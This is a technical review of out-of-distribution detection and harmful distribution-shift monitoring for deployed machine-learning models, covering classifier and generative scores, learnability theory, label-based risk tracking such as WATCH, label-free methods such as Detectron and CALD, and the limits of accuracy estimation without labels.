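Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the spread of the source features. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, and 400 where it is 0.1. Gaussian classes with a common covariance lead to softmax probabilities, so the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. The softmax form doesn't guarantee this, but the score worked well in tests. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on images of house numbers, the basic version detected 55%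 of them at the 95% threshold, compared with 32% for maximum softmax probability. Combining several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring raised this to 96%.

The remaining approach uses a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the source density p(x), and the monitor flags any input whose estimated likelihood is below a threshold. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994.

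### Why a classifier may not register novelty

Li and colleagues argue that refining the formula cannot make scores taken from a classifier reliable, because training rewards a network only for separating its own classes. A network that must tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart can use fur to recognise cats, and has no reason to learn how a cat differs from a dog. They trained such a network, which classified 95% of images correctly, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

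If a foreign input has the same features as a source input, every score computed from the features gives both the same value. This includes softmax and energy, since the logits are computed from the features. To estimate how often foreign and source inputs share features in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their features, with labels showing which images were foreign. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the classifier could not cleanly separate held-out source images from foreign ones on the harder foreign collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear boundary might do better.

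Even when the features do differ, the detector has to use the ones that matter. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used both source and foreign images to find the main directions in which features vary, then kept the number of directions that worked best with the Mahalanobis score. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful directions depended on the foreign collection. For one network, the 32 directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. A team that does not know what foreign inputs to expect cannot choose the directions in advance.

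Scores based on uncertainty have a further problem, because a network can be uncertain when several known labels fit an input as well as when none does. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network has good reason to be uncertain about them even though they come from the source distribution. The AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident when no known label fits. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, and ImageNet networks were often confident about pictures of stripes.

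These results show that a classifier can fail to detect that an input is novel. The evidence on how often classifiers detect novel inputs in practice is more mixed.

### Benchmarks, outlier exposure and larger networks

Detectors can do well on benchmarks where the familiar and foreign images differ in style as well as content. For example, the best Mahalanobis version reached an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In a 2025 benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the source and three foreign collections. With maximum softmax probability, an average of 66.5% of foreign images passed as familiar (FPR95). The table gives part of the benchmark's FPR95 results. The largest-logit score is max_k f_k.

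| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

The bottom row supports the reply that large pretrained networks will reduce the problem. ViT-G/14 DINOv2 was trained on images at internet scale, which should have favored learning many distinctions that ImageNet's labels do not require. Li and colleagues accept that scale helps, but progress is slow. Even with this network, the linear oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle. Some apparent gains also arise because the "foreign" classes were in the pretraining data. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K,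 the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

Outlier exposure gives the classifier examples of foreign inputs during training. Its loss is

E_source[L(f(x), y)] + λ E_outlier[H(U, f(x′))],

where H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U over the classes and the predicted probabilities. It is smallest when the network finds every class equally likely for an outlier, and λ sets how much this counts. With a large web collection as outliers, the average FPR95 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues fell to 8.5%. Training for high energy on outliers and low energy on source images brought it down to 3.3%.

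The success of outlier exposure, which trains a detector on example outliers, depends on whether those examples resemble the inputs the model will receive. Diers and Pigorsch trained a detector to separate a network's outputs on source images from its outputs on photographs of food, and report that it generalised well to other out-of-distribution collections. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most new classes but not handwritten digits. They also trained a network to classify images as keyboards, porcupines or "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as out of distribution but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

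Outlier exposure may also make a network worse at its main task. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy dropped by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, because training had taught the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. Accuracy on source images fell too, but this does not always happen. In the comparison by Diers and Pigorsch, error rates on five source collections were almost the same with and without outlier exposure.

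Some researchers instead measure disagreement among several networks, or among the parameter settings that fit the data about equally well. These should agree where there are many training examples and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that more source data makes the plausible settings converge, so the disagreement shrinks even though the foreign inputs haven't changed. In their experiment, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But they varied only a final linear layer, and enough data will determine its parameters. Deep networks can agree on every source input and still differ on foreign ones, so the effect may be weaker for them.

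Another reply is that a monitor should flag likely errors rather than foreign inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured error detection separately, and found that maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With this goal, the monitor should flag an ambiguous source photograph but can pass a typed digit that the model reads correctly. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they say many users would rather have a model that handles mild changes than one that flags them. But changing the goal does not make the score any better at flagging the dogs that a network confidently called trucks, even though those predictions are errors.

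### High likelihood for foreign images

Generative models learn which inputs occur, not how to separate classes, but they can still assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to images like those they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that computes the density of an image exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 pixel values. The same happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of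 all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Part of the explanation is that house numbers vary less. If the two collections have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

E_foreign[log p(x)] − E_source[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (C_foreign − C_source)},

where H holds the second derivatives of the model's log density at the mean, and the C's are covariance matrices. Near a peak the density curves downwards, so H is negative. If the foreign images also vary less, the product is positive, and they get the higher likelihood. A standard normal distribution shows the effect. Foreign values with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 have an average log density 0.495 higher than the source's own values, and over 3,072 independent dimensions the advantage grows to about 1,520.

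The means of CIFAR-10 and the house-number images are close, but the house-number images vary less in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version of Glow, the approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's parameters. It also correctly predicts that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its likelihood. The calculation does not cover standard Glow, although that model behaves the same way.

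A region of high density can also contain very little probability. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where samples usually fall. The results varied drastically between generative models, even for the same pair of datasets. Typicality also depends on what the analyst measures. As Li and colleagues point out, the centre is highly atypical when judged by its distance from the mean but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

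Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute more of the failure to inaccurate models. As Fang, Li and colleagues summarise their argument in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), tiny errors in the estimated density can make detection fail even when source and foreign inputs do not overlap. A short calculation makes this plausible. If a model spreads 99% of its probability correctly and puts 1% on images that never occur in the source, its average log-likelihood on source images falls by only about 0.01, so training does little to remove the error. Yet if that 1% is concentrated in a small enough region, the density there can be higher than that of any real source image.

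*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that the failures of likelihood are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model, because its generalised typicality test worked well in settings where likelihood had failed. But a test can succeed even with an imperfect model, so this result does not rule out estimation error. If images of house numbers cannot occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, their correct density is zero, and likelihood under an exact model would flag them all.

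When the source and foreign distributions overlap, knowing the exact source density is not enough to choose the best detection rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, both distributions are normal with standard deviation 1, but the source mean is 0 and the foreign mean is 2. Scoring inputs by the exact source density makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious, although foreign values are mostly positive, and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging large values instead gives 0.921, but an analyst can choose that rule only by knowing on which side the foreign values lie.

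### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm that sees only source data can be guaranteed to succeed. They consider a set of possible pairs of source and foreign distributions, and a set ℋ of classifiers that can give an input either a known label or the label "OOD". Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A whose expected excess risk shrinks to zero as its sample S of n source examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair:

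E_S[R(A(S)) − min_{h∈ℋ} R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0.

Here R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out, where R_in is the risk on source inputs, R_out the risk on foreign ones, and α the unknown share of foreign inputs. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, the lowest value that classifiers in ℋ can approach.)

A necessary condition is that, for every α,

min R = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

For detection to be learnable, one classifier must be able to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk on source inputs and on foreign inputs simultaneously. Overlap between the two distributions usually prevents this. Suppose source values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and foreign values from 1 to 3. If 10% of inputs are foreign, accepting everything between 1 and 2 gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are foreign, the figures are reversed. The training data are identical in both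 cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when all pairs of distributions are possible, except with sets of classifiers that cannot vary their decision between "known" and "OOD".

Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection is not always learnable. For standard fully connected neural networks, and for softmax and energy scores built on them, detection across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions is learnable with a suitable architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the result is of little practical use.

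Detection can be learnable under narrower assumptions. If there are finitely many possible source distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk on that source and on every foreign distribution paired with it. Detection is also possible under suitable conditions when all foreign inputs are at least a fixed distance from the source. Foreign classes that closely resemble the source may overlap with it, and then the impossibility results can apply. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the theory from risk to AUROC and again conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

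Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required sample size depend on the pair of distributions. Even under this definition, OOD detection is not always learnable when the two distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. After any finite sample, an unseen point between two training examples could belong to either distribution.

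If the minimum gap τ is known, however, the algorithm can accept every point within τ of a training example, because no foreign input can be that close. As the sample grows, the accepted region covers more of the source. A single sample size works for all pairs if the source regions also have a bounded diameter. The same holds without a gap if the densities are sufficiently smooth and the supports do not overlap.

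These guarantees require enough data, and the amount can be enormous, because the number of small neighbourhoods needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Using a network's features reduces the dimensions, but the gap must then exist between the features. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a rule that accepted every input whose features were close to those of a training example would have accepted most of the dogs.

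## Telling harmful change from harmless change

A test that compares inputs can correctly detect a change that nobody needs to act on. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none was meaningful in practice. The people running a model usually want to know whether it now makes more mistakes.

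Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn this question into a definition. A shift is harmful if

R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + ε_tol,

where ε_tol ≥ 0 is a tolerance that the team fixes in advance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a model with a 10% error rate in the source has suffered a harmful shift once its error rate in the target exceeds 15%. Every other shift counts as benign, including one that makes the model more accurate. A team can also set the tolerance as a proportion of the source risk, or set a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy. Harm therefore depends on the model and the loss function as well as on the data.

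A large shift can be harmless. In an example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions centred at −2 and 2, with standard deviation 1, and the share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%. The KS distance between the old and new inputs is 0.38, twice the threshold for two samples of 100. But a model that separates the classes at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its error rate stays at 2.3%.

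A small shift can also be harmful. Suppose a model is always wrong on one rare type of scan and always right on the rest. If the rare type grows from 1% to 7% of scans, the error rate rises by the same 6 points, which exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. No feature's distribution function moves by more than 0.06, so a KS test on 100 scans would probably miss the change.

A formula in *When to Trust a PFN* by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explains both cases. If the source support covers the target support, the increase in the error rate is

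R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E_P[(r(X, Y) − 1) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y}],

where r is the ratio of target to source density and the last factor is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 otherwise. Examples that the model classifies correctly add nothing to this average, however much their frequency changes. To calculate it, a team must know where the model is wrong, which requires labels.

### Tracking the risk with labels

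When true labels arrive, even late, a team can estimate the target risk directly. The difficulty is that the estimate is noisy and the team will check it many times. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle this with two bounds:

1. From held-out source examples, compute an upper bound U on the source risk that is wrong with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the average target risk so far. The probability that this bound is ever wrong, at any time t, must be at most δ_T.
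3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε_tol.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. If both are 2.5%, the total is 5% for the whole life of the model, compared with 5% a day for an uncorrected daily test. The guarantee requires a bounded loss and independent examples, but the shift need not be a covariate or label shift, and the target distribution may keep changing. The labelled cases must represent the cases the team cares about. If a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients the model flagged, the test tracks the model's risk on those patients alone.

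The safety margin can be large. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, U is about 4.3 percentage points above the measured source error with 1,000 held-out examples and a δ_S of 2.5%, and about 1.4 points above it with 10,000 examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that use the variance of the losses, which are tighter when the losses vary little.

Averaging over the whole history also delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the running average passes 15% only after another 333 cases, even without noise or safety margins. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This detects a late change faster, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence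 sequences* (2023) treats the same problem without a tolerance and finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in risk, so the most damaging shifts are the quickest to detect.

Labels are often too expensive to collect for more than a few cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess labels for the other cases. With n labelled cases (x, y), N unlabelled cases x̃ and guessed labels ŷ, they estimate the risk as

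(η/N) Σ L(ŷ, f(x̃)) + (1/n) Σ [L(y, f(x)) − η L(ŷ, f(x))],

where η sets how much the guesses count. Suppose the guessed labels imply a 12% error rate on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 50 labelled cases the guesses imply 14%, but the true labels show 20%. The guesses are 6 points too low on the labelled cases, so with η = 1 the estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%.

The estimate is unbiased even when the guesses are poor, because the two terms that contain them cancel on average. Good guesses reduce the variance, which tightens the lower bound and triggers the alarm sooner. The false-alarm guarantee remains δ_S + δ_T. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate detection than with labels alone in image classification, language-model monitoring and a telecommunications task. They also allow the monitored model to supply the guesses. With a 0-or-1 loss this would not help, because the model always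 agrees with its own predicted label, so both guessed terms would be zero.

### Conformal p-values and betting

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels, but it tests whether individual errors have become unusual instead of estimating the risk. It first scores how badly each prediction fits its label, using, for example, |y − f(x)| for a numerical prediction. The conformal p-value of a new example is the share of scores at least as large as its own among n reference examples and the new one, with ties broken at random. If four of 99 reference errors are larger than the new error, its p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05.

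If nothing has changed, the new example is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a harmful change, errors tend to be larger and p-values smaller.

To combine the evidence over time, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

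h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the gambler bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If p is evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. A process of this kind is called a martingale.

In a fair game that starts at 1, the probability of ever reaching a wealth of c is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100 and stopped there, the average wealth of all gamblers would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row bring the gambler's wealth to 1.45¹³, or about 125. An alarm set at 100 therefore goes off after 13 such examples, but has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed. If the p-values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, wealth reaches 100 after about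 21 examples.

These figures assume that the gambler still has a wealth of 1 when the change comes. A gambler who had bet on small p-values through 500 unchanged examples would typically have less than a billionth of that left, and would need many more examples to recover. WATCH therefore spreads the wealth across the three values of ε and moves it between them over time. Wealth at ε = 0 is not at risk, so it remains available for later bets.

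### Allowing for mild covariate shift

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm at a harmless change. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model's errors become smaller and the p-values larger. Betting on large p-values can then make the martingale grow enough to raise an alarm.

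WATCH deals with this by weighting the reference examples. It trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from source inputs and uses it to estimate the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). When it computes a p-value, it weights each reference score in proportion to w(x). If young adults have become twice as common relative to other patients, their reference scores count twice as much relative to the others. The method therefore compares a new patient's error with the errors normal for the new mix of patients.

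With the weights, the method instead tests the hypothesis that both P(Y|X) is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct. An alarm means that at least one of these is false. For instance, if the new patients are much older than any in the reference sample, reweighting that sample cannot show what errors are normal for them.

A second martingale, which uses the inputs alone, helps to separate the causes. It scores each input by its distance from its nearest neighbour, and weighting begins only when this monitor has found a change. The two monitors together give three diagnoses:

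| Monitor on inputs | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights absorb |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift, such as a new microbe that is more dangerous to children |

The second row is ambiguous because a mild covariate shift combined with a concept shift would also set off both monitors. Such combinations are common in healthcare. The method also differs from the risk-based definition of harm in having no tolerance. With enough data, a tiny concept shift can cause an alarm, and so can one that makes the labels easier to predict.

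### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues first tested the ordinary and weighted martingales on a harmless covariate shift in American survey data on medical spending, with 3,000 examples and a change after the 500th. The model's prediction intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, still did so after the change. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway. The weighted one did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when the change was mild or medium, but did at the highest strength. The ordinary one raised an alarm even at the mildest strength. The photograph results are averages of only five runs.

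They then introduced concept shifts into three datasets and counted the examples between the change and the alarm. For comparison, they applied the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a tolerance of zero, to how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. The table gives averages over 200 runs. The first two columns of figures are for versions whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The last two are for versions designed to average 20,000 examples before a false alarm.

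| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk test, 1% limit | WATCH, average limit | Risk test, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast as the risk test. This is probably partly because the risk test recorded only whether an interval missed, while the martingale used the size of each error. Under the looser limit, the advantage mostly disappeared and was clear only for superconductors. WATCH still took less computing time, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the looser risk test's grows with the square of that number. A team that can tolerate some increase in risk may prefer the risk test, since it can ignore small increases.

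The first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption from the central theorem. Each weighted p-value can be uniformly distributed without being independent of the earlier ones, and the 1/c bound needs both properties. The fifth version gives a three-observation counterexample and adds the missing condition, bag sufficiency, which requires each new example to be independent of the order of the past examples once their unordered collection is known. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The condition holds automatically for the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests, so the correction does not affect the experiments. The bound still assumes the estimated weights are correct.

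### Testing for disagreement without labels

In many uses the labels arrive too late for any of these methods. Solozobov notes that it can take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid a consumer loan. Several methods are meant to detect harm from unlabelled inputs in the meantime.

One idea is to test how easily a second model trained on the same data can give a different prediction from the first for an input, without doing worse on familiar cases. This should be hard if the training data determine the right answer for that input, and easier if they contain little information about it.

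Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, uses this idea directly. It trains new classifiers to stay accurate on the source data while disagreeing with the original model f on a batch of m new inputs. For each new input, it adds the loss

−[1/(K − 1)] Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x),

where K is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that the new classifier gives to class c. This loss is smallest when the classifier rules out f's answer and spreads its probability evenly over the others. Each new input has weight 1/(m + 1). With ten inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 10/11, less than getting one more source example right, so accuracy on the source data comes first.

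Detectron trains several such classifiers in turn, each on the new inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with f. It repeats this with a fresh batch of source inputs for comparison, and signals a shift if the classifiers disagree with f unusually often on the new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron did better than existing tests on image and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new inputs.

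Their theorem gives less assurance than these results suggest. It shows that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift, but not that the shift raises the risk. It also requires disagreement to be measured on inputs that the new classifiers have not seen, whereas Detectron trains and measures on the same inputs because splitting a batch of ten would leave too few. Detectron can also raise a false alarm when the model is right about inputs on which other classifiers could easily disagree.

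Two other methods address the same problem. According to Solozobov, the method of Amoukou and colleagues (2024) trains a separate model to estimate the monitored model's errors and tracks these estimates over time. It does not rely on disagreement. Zhang and colleagues object that its false-alarm guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. D3M (2025) is closer to Detectron. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a three-stage Bayesian test that perturbs a trained classifier and has guarantees for both false alarms and detection.

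### CALD

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the disagreement idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from millions of artificial tables. A PFN receives a table of labelled examples together with new rows, and predicts the new labels without any further training. Since retraining such a network for every check would be impractical, their method, CALD, briefly adjusts only its last part, the decoder:

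1. Set aside some labelled source examples, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled inputs and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor's labels correctly while moving away from its own predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchor, then restore the decoder.
5. Do this for 50 batches of source inputs, then for the new batch. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the source results.

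A low anchor loss is a warning sign because the loss falls on unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, unlearning the predictions interferes with getting the anchor right, which keeps the loss high. On unfamiliar inputs, the two goals interfere less. If the settings are fixed in advance and batches are independent, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. In tests without a shift, the measured rate averaged between 6.4% and 6.8%.

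The main experiment covered 14 datasets and two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. The table averages the results over each group. GradOrth is a score based on the network's gradients.

| Method | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
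| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 45% | 95% |
| Test on output probabilities | 47% | 88% |
| GradOrth | 64% | 76% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance, but it raised false alarms on benign shifts 43% of the time. It flagged every batch of bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, and every batch of hospital-readmission data, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points. CALD with TabPFN did no better overall than some much simpler scores.

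The comparison also favours CALD, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. A team waiting for an unknown shift cannot do this, and the false-alarm guarantee does not cover a rate chosen this way. With one fixed rate, the average AUROC hardly changed, but the AUROC for TabICL on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.996 to 0.769.

A further experiment required the network's average confidence to have dropped as well before CALD raised an alarm. With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, this increased the share of benign batches that correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, and lowered detection of harmful shifts from 80% to 77%. In the paper's detailed results, the confidence drop alone raised no alarm on 76% of benign batches and detected 97% of harmful ones, far more than CALD detected with or without the extra condition. Relying on the confidence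 drop alone would fail with a model that stays confident when it is wrong, as image classifiers often do.

### What the theory covers and what the monitors miss

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift. The theorem requires ε < γ/B, where ε measures how similar the network's features are for the anchor and the shifted inputs, γ measures how strongly the two training goals interfere on source data, and B is a bound on the sizes involved. The condition failed on all ten benchmarks they tested, where their estimates of ε ranged from 0.50 to 0.99 and those of γ/B never exceeded 0.01.

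They attribute this to worst-case constants, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem needs γ to be positive and its estimate was negative on eight of the ten benchmarks. Measurements made during the adjustment provide better support: the goals interfered more on source inputs than on shifted ones in nine of ten datasets. The mechanism therefore seems real, but the evidence that it detects ordinary shifts is experimental.

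CALD responds to the size of a shift as well as its harm. In an artificial example with two features, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which does not affect accuracy. CALD stayed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms for moves of 2.1 and 7.1.

Concept shifts are a more basic problem, since some of the harm they cause provably cannot be detected without labels. Nguyen and colleagues swapped only the class labels in ten datasets, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of them, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. On the tenth, a forest-cover dataset, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 only because the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs.

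Solozobov found the same with simpler monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. The four monitors tracked the features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. When Solozobov altered the features, the population stability index rose by up to 1.84, far above the 0.2 that companies commonly use as an alarm level. When he changed only which loans counted as defaults, none of the monitors changed.

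## What cannot be known without labels

Suppose two hospitals use the same pneumonia detector on X-rays from the same distribution, but one counts every possible pneumonia as a case and the other counts only confirmed ones. The detector is right on 90% of images by the first standard and 70% by the second. A procedure that estimates accuracy from the images alone receives the same data at both hospitals, so it gives the same estimate at both. An estimate of 90% is 20 points too high at the second hospital. An estimate of 80% is 10 points off at each, and any other estimate is further off at one of them.

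The argument applies to any two targets with the same inputs and different labels. If the model's accuracies there are a₁ and a₂ and the procedure's estimate is e, then

|e − a₁| + |e − a₂| ≥ |a₁ − a₂|,

so in at least one target the estimate misses by half the difference or more. Collecting more inputs does not help, because they have the same distribution in both targets. With two classes and every label reversed, a model with 90% accuracy in one target would have 10% in the other, and any estimate would be at least 40 points off in one of them.

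The same limit applies to alarms. If the first hospital matches the source, every alarm a monitor raises there is false. The monitor raises alarms at the same rate at the second hospital, so its power to detect the different labels is no better than its false-alarm rate. Solozobov makes this point about any statistic computed from inputs, and it explains why neither CALD nor Solozobov's own monitors responded when only the labels changed.

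Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of P(X, Y) and Q(X), an analyst can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions leave exactly one possible Q(Y|X). If two versions of Q(Y|X) remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for the target. For one particular model, an analyst needs only the average probability that its answers are right.

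### Assumptions that make accuracy knowable

Three assumptions are common, and unlabelled data can refute some parts of them.

| Assumption | How it gives the accuracy | What unlabelled data can check |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with source support covering the target | Weight each labelled source example by q(x)/p(x) | Whether target inputs fall outside the source support, but not whether P(Y\|X) is unchanged |
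| Label shift | Estimate the new label frequencies, then weight source examples by q(y)/p(y) | Whether any mix of the source classes could produce the target inputs |
| A stable link between confidence and accuracy | Convert the model's confidence on target inputs into an accuracy | Nothing about the link itself |

For the diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, such a check can rule out label shift only in some cases. Under label shift, between 10% and 90% of the test's results are positive, whatever the prevalence. A clinic with 5% positive results could therefore rule out label shift, but the clinic with 11.6% could not. At that second clinic, the test is wrong for 10% of patients under label shift and for only 6% under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two normal distributions, and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work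 for both kinds of shift.

Other assumptions allow more to change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that accuracy is identifiable when the labels and a few features shift together. But unlabelled data cannot confirm that everything else stayed the same.

### Thresholds on confidence

The simplest label-free estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence on the target inputs. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target, but neural networks are usually overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled source data, reduces overconfidence on the source but often not on the target.

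Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method Garg and colleagues propose, does not take the confidence values literally:

1. Score each held-out source example by the model's confidence.
2. Choose the threshold t so that the share of source examples scoring below t equals the model's source error rate.
3. Estimate the target error rate as the share of target inputs scoring below t.

If a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 source images, the threshold lies just above the 100th lowest score. If 230 of 1,000 target images score below it, the estimated error rate is 23%. The estimate is correct if the number of target images below the threshold equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same images.

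The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The middle method trains two networks from different random starts and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error rate. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's categories into broader classes, so that a network can be tested on kinds of animal or object that were missing from its training data.

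| Source and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
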